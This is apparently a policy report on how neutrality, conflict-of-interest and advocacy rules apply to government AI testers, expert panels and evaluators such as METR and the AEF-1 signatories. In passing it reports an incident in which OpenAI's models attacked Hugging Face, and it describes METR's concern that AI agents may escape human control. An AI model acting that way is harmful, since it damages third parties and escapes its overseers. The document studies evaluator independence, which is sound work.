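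Two cases involving Margaret Haydon, a vet at Canada's health department, show the limits of this exception. In 1998 she and a colleague said on television that their managers were pressing them to approve veterinary drugs they thought unsafe. The department reprimanded them, but a federal court overturned the reprimand because the public had an interest in hearing about the danger. In 2001 Haydon told a newspaper that a ban on Brazilian beef had more to do with a trade dispute than with health. The department suspended her, and this time the courts upheld the penalty. She had first-hand knowledge of the drugs but had not worked on the beef decision. If courts treated AI the same way, a tester could probably warn the public about a dangerous model they had examined themselves, but would have much less protection if they speculated about a minister's motives for approving it.

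In *Osborne v. Canada (Treasury Board)* (1991), six years after *Fraser*, the same court struck down a law that barred nearly all federal public servants from working for or against a party or candidate. The court agreed that a neutral public service was important, but found the ban too broad because it treated clerks and senior policy advisers alike. Canada may still restrict public servants' partisan activity, as long as the limits take account of a person's job.

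The High Court of Australia was less sympathetic in *Comcare v Banerji* (2019). Michaela Banerji worked for the immigration department and posted more than 9,000 tweets under a false name, many of them attacking the department, its policies and politicians on both sides. The department identified her and dismissed her. She argued that anonymous tweets could not damage trust in the public service, but the court unanimously upheld the dismissal. Anonymous authors risk being identified, as she was, and readers then know that the critic worked for the government. A tester who posts anonymously about AI companies takes the same risk.

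The European Union mostly relies on advance notice. Article 17a of its Staff Regulations, which also applies to contract staff at the AI Office, gives officials freedom of expression as long as they respect the principles of loyalty and impartiality. Officials who want to publish anything about the EU's work must tell their employer first. The employer then has 30 working days to object in writing, and it can object only if it can show that publication could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. If it does not reply in that time, the official can publish. The British clearance rule has no deadline, so a department can stop an article by never answering.

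EU officials who skip the procedure can lose their jobs. Bernard Connolly, who ran the European Commission unit dealing with monetary policy, published a book in 1995 attacking the planned single currency without asking permission. The Commission dismissed him, and the Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in 2001. The Court said officials may criticise their employer, but Connolly had publicly opposed the policy he was responsible for carrying out and had insulted colleagues. The case arose under an older rule that required permission, but an AI Office official who published a book against the AI Act could face similar discipline.

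### When staff cannot publish findings

A common objection to neutrality rules is that governments can use them to hide facts as well as opinions. Some evidence for this comes from Canada, where the government tightened control over its scientists' contact with the media from 2007. In a 2013 survey by their union, 24 per cent of respondents, nearly a thousand people, said someone had asked them to leave out or change information for non-scientific reasons. Only about a quarter of the scientists replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. A later labour agreement gave government scientists the right to speak about their own research without becoming official spokespeople.

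The halt to the US centre's public evaluations in June 2026 is the closest example in AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the June executive order. The article relies on unnamed sources quoted in the Wall Street Journal. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, so a disagreement over who should do this work may also have contributed.

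Security is a legitimate reason to withhold some results, such as instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. Even Budd, who praised the centre's public work, asked only that the administration let it publish "to the extent possible". But security does not explain the pattern very well. NIST (2026) released an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They disclosed that the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 17 for Kimi K3. Whoever approved the report cannot have thought that all results about American models' hacking abilities were too dangerous to publish.

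An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November was too broad in saying that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The centre's list of publications on NIST's website also includes an item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. The list has no new evaluation devoted to an American model since the halt, but the most recent one is a joint test with the UK institute from the Biden years, so the centre had apparently stopped publishing such evaluations well before June 2026.

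Publishing tests of foreign models while saying nothing about domestic ones looks like bias between parties, even if every published number is correct. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's official mandate, which includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. This adds to the impression of bias, because the organisation officially favours the United States even if its staff follow every rule on political neutrality.

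Some findings about Chinese models have disappeared too. In its AI plan, the administration told the centre to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna complained in August that the centre's latest evaluations no longer included this information, and asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking its reports.

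None of these accounts mentions a tester expressing an opinion or officials using a neutrality rule to stop the reports. The officials controlled what the centre published, and after *Garcetti* its staff could hardly claim a constitutional right to publish. The objection is therefore only partly right about this case, but rules that discourage staff from speaking do make it harder for outsiders to learn that somebody has withheld a finding. American whistleblower law helps a little. Since 2012 it has covered employees who reveal censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe that the censorship breaks the law or creates, for example, a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They can take classified results to an inspector general but not to the press.

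The testing rules are also hard to examine. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined, in a letter from Cairncross's office, to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement that month.

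### Reporting to the White House

Cairncross was also gaining influence over the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed another report by The Information, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. About six months earlier, around the time of Collin Burns's removal, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre's published mandate says only that it will "coordinate" with the science office and other agencies.

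The main argument for closer ties is that the centre has had too little influence. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The centre's tests seemed to have little influence when the government blocked Mythos and Fable. ABC News reports that supporters also hope the move would bring more prominence and perhaps more money. Congress allocates the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

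Britain offers some support for this argument. Transformer says the UK institute has more influence across government than the US centre and close links to the prime minister's office. The institute still publishes a good deal, so a testing body can work near the head of government and speak publicly.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press cites no example of an altered result, but the reporting line makes the fear reasonable. Cairncross helped to order the pause in publication, and the centre's leaders would now answer to him. He could influence what the centre tests and then decide whether anyone outside government hears about it. Neutrality rules are supposed to protect the president's confidence in the testers. The arrangement might increase that confidence while giving developers and the public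 less reason to believe the testers.

Transformer argues that Congress could protect the centre from political pressure by writing its role into law, as a pending bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee public access to its findings unless the law also required officials to publish them by a deadline and give written reasons for withholding anything.

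## How do expert panels treat members who have taken sides?

Governments also take advice from outside experts, who mostly keep their jobs at universities or other organisations while they serve on a panel. They have usually published opinions, since publishing is how they became known as experts. Appointing bodies deal with this in two main ways. Under the exclusion model, they reject people with fixed positions or limit their role. Under the balance model, they accept them and appoint others who disagree with them.

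Excluding experts who have taken sides is easy to explain to the public, and it keeps out people whom no evidence would persuade. But it favours experts who have kept their opinions to themselves, as Rehnquist said of judges, and it leaves fewer people to choose from. Balancing a panel keeps the outspoken experts, on the assumption that members will catch each other's mistakes. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, accepts that a panel may need one strong view to offset another. But balancing only works in a group. If a single evaluator decides how hard to push a model during a test, nobody with the opposite view can object.

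### Bias and conflicts of interest

The US National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science, use some of each model. Under their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), bias ordinarily comes from views that are "largely intellectually motivated" or from close association with a group. A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. A relevant conflict keeps a person off a committee unless the Academies consider it unavoidable and disclose it. Bias usually does not keep a person off, and the Academies may deliberately appoint people with opposing biases.

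Public statements such as speeches, interviews, testimony or books may commit someone to a fixed position, but under the policy the Academies ordinarily treat this as "a potential source of bias but not a conflict of interest". It can become a conflict if the person also has a related interest or duty, such as being the current president of a professional society that takes the same position. The Academies also exclude anyone "totally committed to a particular point of view" and unwilling, or reasonably perceived as unwilling, to consider contrary evidence. This is close to the closed-mind standard for disqualifying American rulemakers, but easier to meet because a reasonable perception of unwillingness is enough.

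Critics have mostly complained about financial conflicts of interest. CSPI, a consumer group, examined the Academies' panels and reported serious breaches of the rules on conflicts and balance. But it counted any financial tie to a relevant company in the previous five years as a direct conflict, while the Academies counted only current interests, so they disagreed partly about what counts as a conflict. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that undisclosed conflicts had made the Academies' advice less valuable, and gave a report on drug prices as an example (POGO 2021).

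The Academies adopted a new policy in 2021 and now rely more on disclosure. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, last revised in January 2025, requires committee candidates to list public statements, including social media posts, from the past five years that take a position on an issue central to the committee's work. The Academies disclose relevant statements when they form the committee and again in its report. Only a financial conflict bars someone from appointment, with rare exceptions. The president of the professional society would now apparently have to disclose that role but could serve, unless the society had money at stake.

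The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives the example of an oversight board member who has written an opinion piece against focusing on cars' fuel efficiency, when the board is considering a study of that subject. The member must tell the rest of the board about the piece, so that the others can take it into account when they weigh what the member says, but the member still takes a full part in the decision. The Academies are stricter about what they do as an institution, and in *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* they promise to refuse any project that appears to be advocacy or to have "a foregone conclusion".

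The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, adopted a similar distinction in 2011. An international council of science academies that reviewed its work in 2010 had suggested, according to an IPCC background paper, that it look at the American policy. In its current policy, the IPCC (2024) defines bias as a strongly held point of view on a particular issue, and tells those who choose authors to manage it by picking people with different perspectives. A conflict of interest exists where someone "could secure a direct and material gain" from an IPCC report's conclusions, so a sincere belief alone is not a conflict.

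The IPCC's policy has no equivalent of the Academies' exclusion for people who are totally committed to a view. Instead, the IPCC requires its reports to be neutral about policy. A scientist who campaigns for a carbon tax can therefore help write a chapter on carbon taxes, but the chapter cannot recommend one. People who campaign for a living are harder cases, because the policy also treats professional interests that could significantly impair objectivity as conflicts. Authors may have to disclose a seat on the board of an advocacy group, for example. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher whose salary comes from a group that campaigns for a ban has a professional interest to declare as well as an opinion.

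### What counts as balance?

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, as quoted in Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*, most committees that advise US federal agencies must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work they do. The appointing official must also not influence them inappropriately. Since 1997, a separate part of the Act has required the National Academies, when working for the government, to make their best efforts to achieve fair balance, but it lets them determine what that is.

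The Act doesn't define fair balance, and judges have struggled with it. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit ruled against consumer groups that had sued over a committee on germs in food, which had no consumer advocates as members. The three judges wrote separate opinions. One thought the committee was balanced enough, another that courts had no usable standard for deciding the question, and the third that the government had broken the law.

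People can disagree about which differences among panel members matter. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* criticised a committee on whether medical research still needs monkeys and other primates. Three of the committee's four specific questions concerned alternatives to animal testing, but only three of its 13 members had any expertise in those alternatives, while ten had used animals in their research. The Academies could have chosen members from many fields and institutions and still left this imbalance. A panel on AI could likewise include lawyers, economists and computer scientists who all expected a catastrophe, or who all thought the idea absurd.

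Giving each side equal numbers is not a good answer either, because an evenly split panel gives a misleading picture of the evidence when nearly all the specialists in a field agree. AI researchers disagree much more about catastrophic risk than doctors do about most childhood vaccines, so a wide range of opinion is easier to justify on an AI panel. But American courts have recently had to decide what balance requires on the vaccine committee.

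### The US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had founded an anti-vaccine group, removed all 17 members. He said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that only a clean sweep would restore public confidence. BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge* reports that several observers saw the replacements as sharing Kennedy's scepticism of vaccines.

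The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July, and in January 2026 Judge Brian Murphy let the case proceed. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Medical groups’ challenge to Kennedy-backed vaccine policies can proceed, US judge rules*, Murphy found it plausible that Kennedy had appointed the new members only because they agreed with him. AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026) reports that on 16 March Murphy blocked 13 appointments made since June 2025 and suspended every vote the new committee had taken. These included votes to weaken recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. This was a preliminary order, based on Murphy's view that the medical groups would probably win.

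Murphy's reasoning relied heavily on expertise and procedure. Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* notes that the court found meaningful vaccine expertise in only about six of the 15 members, although the committee's charter requires members to know the subject. Kennedy had also replaced the original members in about two days, without the usual vetting. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how many vaccine sceptics a balanced committee could have, or whether it needs any. A minister who took more time and chose well-qualified people with the same opinions as Kennedy's appointees would be harder to challenge.

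The government appealed against only the part of Murphy's order that blocked the 13 members. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that a federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 6 October 2026. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain what legal authority Murphy had to block the members, and that it was hard to tell exactly what harm the block was meant to prevent. The court did not rule that day. By then the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The government said that Kennedy could not rebuild it because a court might block any new appointees too.

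Kennedy cited conflicts of interest, but the lawsuit was about opinions and qualifications, which removing conflicts does not balance. The case also shows the drawbacks of enforcing balance through the courts. The original members had been gone for nine months before Murphy acted, and afterwards the country had no working committee to advise on flu shots. The same Act covers the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is preparing Trump's report on AI risks. If its members all favoured one side, critics could sue, but the report might well be out before a judge ruled.

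### The dismissal of David Nutt

Ministers can also remove a single adviser for speaking out. David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology, chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The council had advised the government to keep cannabis in Class C, the category for the least harmful illegal drugs, but ministers moved it up to Class B in January 2009. That month Nutt published a journal article comparing the dangers of ecstasy with those of horse riding. He estimated that riding caused serious harm about once in every 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in every 10,000 doses. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, told him to apologise.

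In a lecture published that October, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt on 30 October. Johnson wrote in a letter to the Guardian that Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

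Johnson had a reasonable concern. The head of an official council can attract a lot of attention, and a minister may be less frank with an adviser who is likely to attack the resulting policy in public. But Johnson's complaint was about loyalty, and it did not show that Nutt ignored evidence or would give worse advice in future. Many of Nutt's statements were findings that other scientists could check, and his criticism of the cannabis decision repeated advice the council had already published. He had not prejudged the question, because he spoke after the council had considered it and the government had decided it.

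Scientists drew up their own principles for the treatment of independent advisers, and the government published an official set in March 2010. Under the official principles, advisers may publish their research, talk to the media and explain their advice in public even if it contradicts government policy, subject to confidentiality. They should make clear in what capacity they are speaking and respect the government's right to weigh other considerations. Ministers should explain publicly why they have rejected scientific advice. An earlier draft asked ministers and advisers to work towards a "shared position", but the government dropped this after scientists objected that it could be used to silence them.

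Under the Ministerial Code, which sets standards of conduct for ministers, ministers should now have regard to these principles. This protects advisers less than a legal right would, and a minister can still end an appointment. But Johnson would have found it harder to justify dismissing Nutt under the new principles, which expressly allow the kind of disagreement Johnson objected to.

### The EU's scientific panel on AI

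As well as giving general advice, the EU's panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a particular general-purpose model that seems to pose a serious risk across the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The AI Office can then demand documents from the developer, test the model and request changes. An alert needs a simple majority of members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

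The rules on independence mainly concern ties to companies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests, commit to acting in the public interest and keep confidential information secret. The European Commission can dismiss members who break these rules. The AI Act also requires them to be impartial and objective and to take no instructions from anyone (ai-act-law.eu). The implementing regulation's articles on independence and confidentiality do not stop members from campaigning for a policy.

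The form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) included a question headed "Public statements and positions". Applicants had to declare any expert opinion or testimony they had given for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process over the past five years. They also had to declare any office or other position in which they had "defended an opinion" on AI. A professor who had signed an open letter in a personal capacity could apparently answer no, although a later question covered anything else that might seem to undermine the applicant's independence. The American form is clearer because it covers all relevant public statements.

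Answering yes did not automatically disqualify anyone. If Commission staff found a conflict of interest, they could reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain votes or not drafting certain opinions. This is a sensible compromise, but asking about personal opinions on a conflict-of-interest form blurs a distinction that the National Academies and the IPCC are careful to make. Officials must then decide when a strong opinion becomes a conflict.

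The regulation also does not require a balance of opinion about how dangerous AI is. The Commission must consider expertise, gender and nationality, and choose one to three members from each participating European country if there are suitable applicants. Excluding people who work for AI companies removes an obvious source of conflicts of interest, but it could also remove some of the experts most likely to question an alert. A separate advisory forum gives industry a say, but it doesn't vote on alerts.

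The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the 60 members. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who signed the October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence, and at least one researcher who has worked at the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the statement that called Anthropic unsafe. A developer could raise either fact in court if an alert led to action against it, though neither shows that the member would vote for an alert without good evidence. It is uncertain whether EU judges would treat a campaigner as strictly as the expert in *D & A Pharma*, who was working on a rival product.

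### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established by resolution in August 2025, has no such powers over companies. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. They review existing research and produce an annual summary report that should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". As at the IPCC, the non-prescriptive limit applies to what the panel publishes together. The resolution balances the membership by region and gender and allows no more than two members from the same country or institution, but it does not bar members from advocacy.

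Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated its advisory panel. The report describes risks and possible ways to reduce them but makes no policy recommendations.

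Bengio makes many recommendations in a personal capacity. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2024, while chairing the report, he publicly supported a California bill that would have required safety measures from the developers of large models, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI designed to be safer. It might attract more funding if governments took the dangers of AI more seriously, so the Academies' old rule about people who hold office in a group with a fixed position could be relevant to him too.

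Even though the report makes no recommendations, the chair's judgment still affects it. The report concentrates on risks, and somebody has to decide how much space each risk gets and how to describe weak evidence. A chair who expects a catastrophe may make these choices differently from one who doesn't. Readers who dislike Bengio's campaigning can also easily use it as an excuse to ignore the report. The 2010 review of the IPCC noted that critics had accused IPCC leaders of promoting particular climate policies, and warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the organisation's credibility.

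There is still a good case for the arrangement. Bengio would probably have the same expectations about AI if he never gave interviews, and his interviews show readers which passages to check. The other authors and the government nominees can object to a slanted summary. A government that rejects his policies can also use the report, since a minister who wants stronger cyber defences has as much use for a finding that models are getting better at hacking as one who wants a pause. A rule against advocacy might also have kept one of the best-known researchers in the field from working on the report.

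This defence is more convincing for an ordinary author than for the chair. The balance model works by giving people with different views a similar say, but the chair has more influence over the final text than anyone else and is the person most readers associate with it. The UN panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The AI Safety Report could balance opinions in the same way by adding a co-chair who is less worried than Bengio about catastrophe, and both could then keep saying what they think.

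## What do independence rules for auditors and evaluators say about advocacy?

A company usually has only one auditor, so it can't balance one outspoken auditor with another, as an advisory panel can with its members. Accountants therefore rely on detailed independence rules, which treat advocacy as a threat to an auditor's objectivity. These rules are aimed at advocacy on behalf of a client and barely cover an auditor's opinions on public policy.

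### Speaking for a client

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code of ethics that many countries use. The code lists five threats to objectivity. An auditor might own shares in the client (self-interest), have to check their own earlier work (self-review), be too friendly with the client's managers (familiarity), or fear losing the contract (intimidation). The fifth is the advocacy threat, which arises when an accountant promotes a client's position so far that they compromise their own objectivity. The code's examples include promoting a client's shares, taking its side in a lawsuit and lobbying for legislation on its behalf.

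Accountants must ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, they must remove the cause, add a safeguard such as a second reviewer, or turn down the work. The code also bans some advocacy outright. For example, an audit firm may not argue a client's side of a tax dispute in court if the sum is large enough to matter to the accounts.

American law is similar. Under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), auditors are not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that they could not judge impartially. The SEC considers, among other things, whether a relationship makes the auditor an advocate for the client. Auditors may not give expert opinions to support a client in litigation or before a regulator, but they may testify about the work they did and explain their conclusions. An AI evaluator under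 the same rule could tell Congress the results of its tests on a model, but could not argue for a weaker law on the developer's behalf.

The SEC enforced this rule against the accounting firm Ernst & Young in 2014. A subsidiary had lobbied congressional staff for two companies the firm audited, and the firm paid about $4 million to settle the case.

An advocacy threat arises only when an auditor promotes a client's position. Audit firms regularly comment on proposed accounting rules, and a partner who thinks corporate taxes are too low can say so in a newspaper. A strong opinion could still be a problem, because the IESBA code requires accountants not to let bias compromise their judgment. The code has specific procedures for shares and lawsuits, but none for opinions.

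Accountants worry mostly about leniency, because the client pays the auditor and wants a clean report. People who object to outspoken AI evaluators often worry instead that someone who campaigns against AI companies will judge them too harshly. The advocacy threat does not cover that case, though it would apply to an evaluator who lobbied for a developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) mentions a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress. An evaluator of Anthropic's models who promoted the bill at the company's request would fit the accountants' definition, but one who supported it out of conviction would not, and outsiders might struggle to tell the two apart.

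### Certification bodies

Other organisations certify that a company has proper procedures for managing areas such as quality or information security. The international standard for these certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, lists nearly the same threats as the accountants' code but leaves out advocacy. Its definition of impartiality explains objectivity as the absence or resolution of conflicts of interest, though a note mentions "open-mindedness" and "lack of prejudice" as related terms. The detailed rules follow from the concern with conflicts of interest. For instance, someone who has advised a company on its management system should generally not audit it for two years afterwards.

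A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers bodies that certify how companies manage AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and so starts from the same list of threats. Kalkar and colleagues suggest using it as a basis for licensing AI evaluators.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for notified bodies, which are organisations that governments authorise to check certain high-risk AI systems before companies sell them. A notified body must be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its staff may not help to design or market such systems, represent those who do, or engage in any activity that might conflict with their independence of judgement. This last rule could cover an inspector who campaigned to ban the kind of product they inspect, but the Act's example is consultancy, so the rule is probably meant to prevent business ties. Notified bodies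 do not check frontier general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises.

### The AEF-1 standard

AI evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, the research organisation RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio among the Forum's other founding members, and notes that the EU's AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

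AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator must have enough access to the model, computing power and time, and must control the scope, methods and presentation of the results. The developer may not control the evaluator through ownership or money. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Anyone who owns shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in the evaluation.

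These provisions are about money, jobs and control. Adan and colleagues, drawing partly on AEF-1, define an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies the computers and funding. This definition concerns outside influence, so a tester who resisted all pressure from a company but had decided years ago that its models were dangerous could count as fully independent.

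The AI Evaluator Forum itself engages in advocacy. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) urges every frontier company to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own senior risk staff. More than 100 people signed it, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. They signed in a personal capacity, with affiliations listed "for identification only". The signatories disagree about much else. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to surpass humans soon and considers it extremely dangerous, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has long argued that such fears are exaggerated.

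Some of the signatories have a career interest in the policy, because evaluators would gain work and influence if companies did what the letter asks. But they know better than most people what access a proper test needs, and the letter does not accuse any company of wrongdoing. It also applies the balance model from expert panels to testing, by asking companies to use several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them explain publicly where their conclusions differ.

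Some evaluators have added rules of their own. SecureBio has published principles that expand on AEF-1. The British evaluator Apollo Research describes four rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It does not accept payment that depends on an evaluation's result, nor grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its research. None of the four rules restricts what staff may say about policy, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken in the US Senate about the risk of misaligned AI.

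### What METR's staff may say

METR is unusually open about what it fears. It describes itself as studying whether developers are "on track to lose control" of the most advanced AI agents, and its mission is to publish evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It thinks AI will probably be able to do most of what humans can at some point, and that humanity could then lose control of systems whose goals conflict with human goals.

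Holding this general view doesn't mean prejudging any particular model, but a sceptic may suspect that an organisation set up to give early warnings will always find something to warn about. An experiment METR ran in 2025 is some evidence against this. METR found that AI tools made 16 experienced programmers about 19 per cent slower, although they had expected to be faster. The result counted against the view that AI was about to take over software development. One experiment can't show that METR is always this open-minded, but it shows that METR is willing to publish a result that makes AI look less capable.

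METR also requires staff to use only public information when they comment on AI developers. Staff may make specific points, for example that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at a certain kind of task. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain capability. METR warns staff that they could leak secrets by forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

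These limits are meant to protect confidentiality. If a tester with access to unreleased models says that no company can do something, listeners may learn what those models can't do. But the limits should also make staff look more impartial, because they rule out most general condemnation of a company while allowing criticism that others can check. A tester who followed them could say that a company's safety policy has a gap but should not sign a statement calling the company unsafe. The published excerpts do not restrict opinions about legislation or the future of AI.

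METR asks staff who work on a risk assessment to write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest. They consider whether a reasonable outsider who read those details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The test resembles the fair-minded observer test in British law and is broad enough to cover friendships and job offers as well as shares. But METR applies the test to itself, so its own staff have to guess what an outsider would think.

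### The dispute over METR

METR became much more prominent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "such as METR" ongoing, employee-like access. Critics quickly raised several different complaints about whether METR was independent enough.

Some were about personal and career interests. METR had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano's appointment to the US institute had caused a dispute in 2024. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This is relevant, but it leaves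 open when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the post. Curi also noted that an Anthropic employee had just left to work for METR. AI companies and safety officials responded that the research community has always been small and that former company employees are well suited to evaluating models.

Other complaints were about money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a less direct charge against the whole Forum, which by then had twelve members. The charge is that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would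 react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators belonged to a group called "Cleaner Futures".

One of METR's supporters fits this description. METR has received donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early investment in Anthropic. Tallinn has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity. If he had any influence on METR, his investment would be a reason to go easy on Anthropic and his warnings would be a reason to be hard on it. A rule about financial interests would cover only the investment.

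Curi also reported that critics had singled out people at METR for their close ties to effective altruism. In 2024, Christiano faced the same complaint about his associations. Neither Curi's article nor Bak-Coleman's first post identifies a METR result that these ties distorted.

Friendships with company staff are harder to dismiss as a threat to independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges appreciates METR's candour but argues that it would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that two of its partners had become too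 close to executives at companies they audited, one of them in a romantic relationship. In its disclosure, METR doesn't describe how close its staff are to the people whose work they assess, so the comparison may not hold for every evaluation.

SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. These objections are about power, and would apply even if METR's staff had no friends at Anthropic and no opinions about AI.

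Kalkar and colleagues come closest to accusing evaluators of prejudgment, though their criticism is of the field in general. They cite researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who found that evaluators and company staff often share "similar schools of thought" about AI risks. The researchers feared an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny. The worry is reasonable because testers who all expect the same danger may all overlook another one, and rules about shares or job offers would not reveal this problem.

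### Gaps in AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 2026), Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine, and lists five gaps in the standard.

The most serious concern is that AEF-1's employment question covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and job offers. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, yet the correct answer to the AEF-1 question was "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the question required. Bak-Coleman also points to an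 economist who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report did not mention the earlier job.

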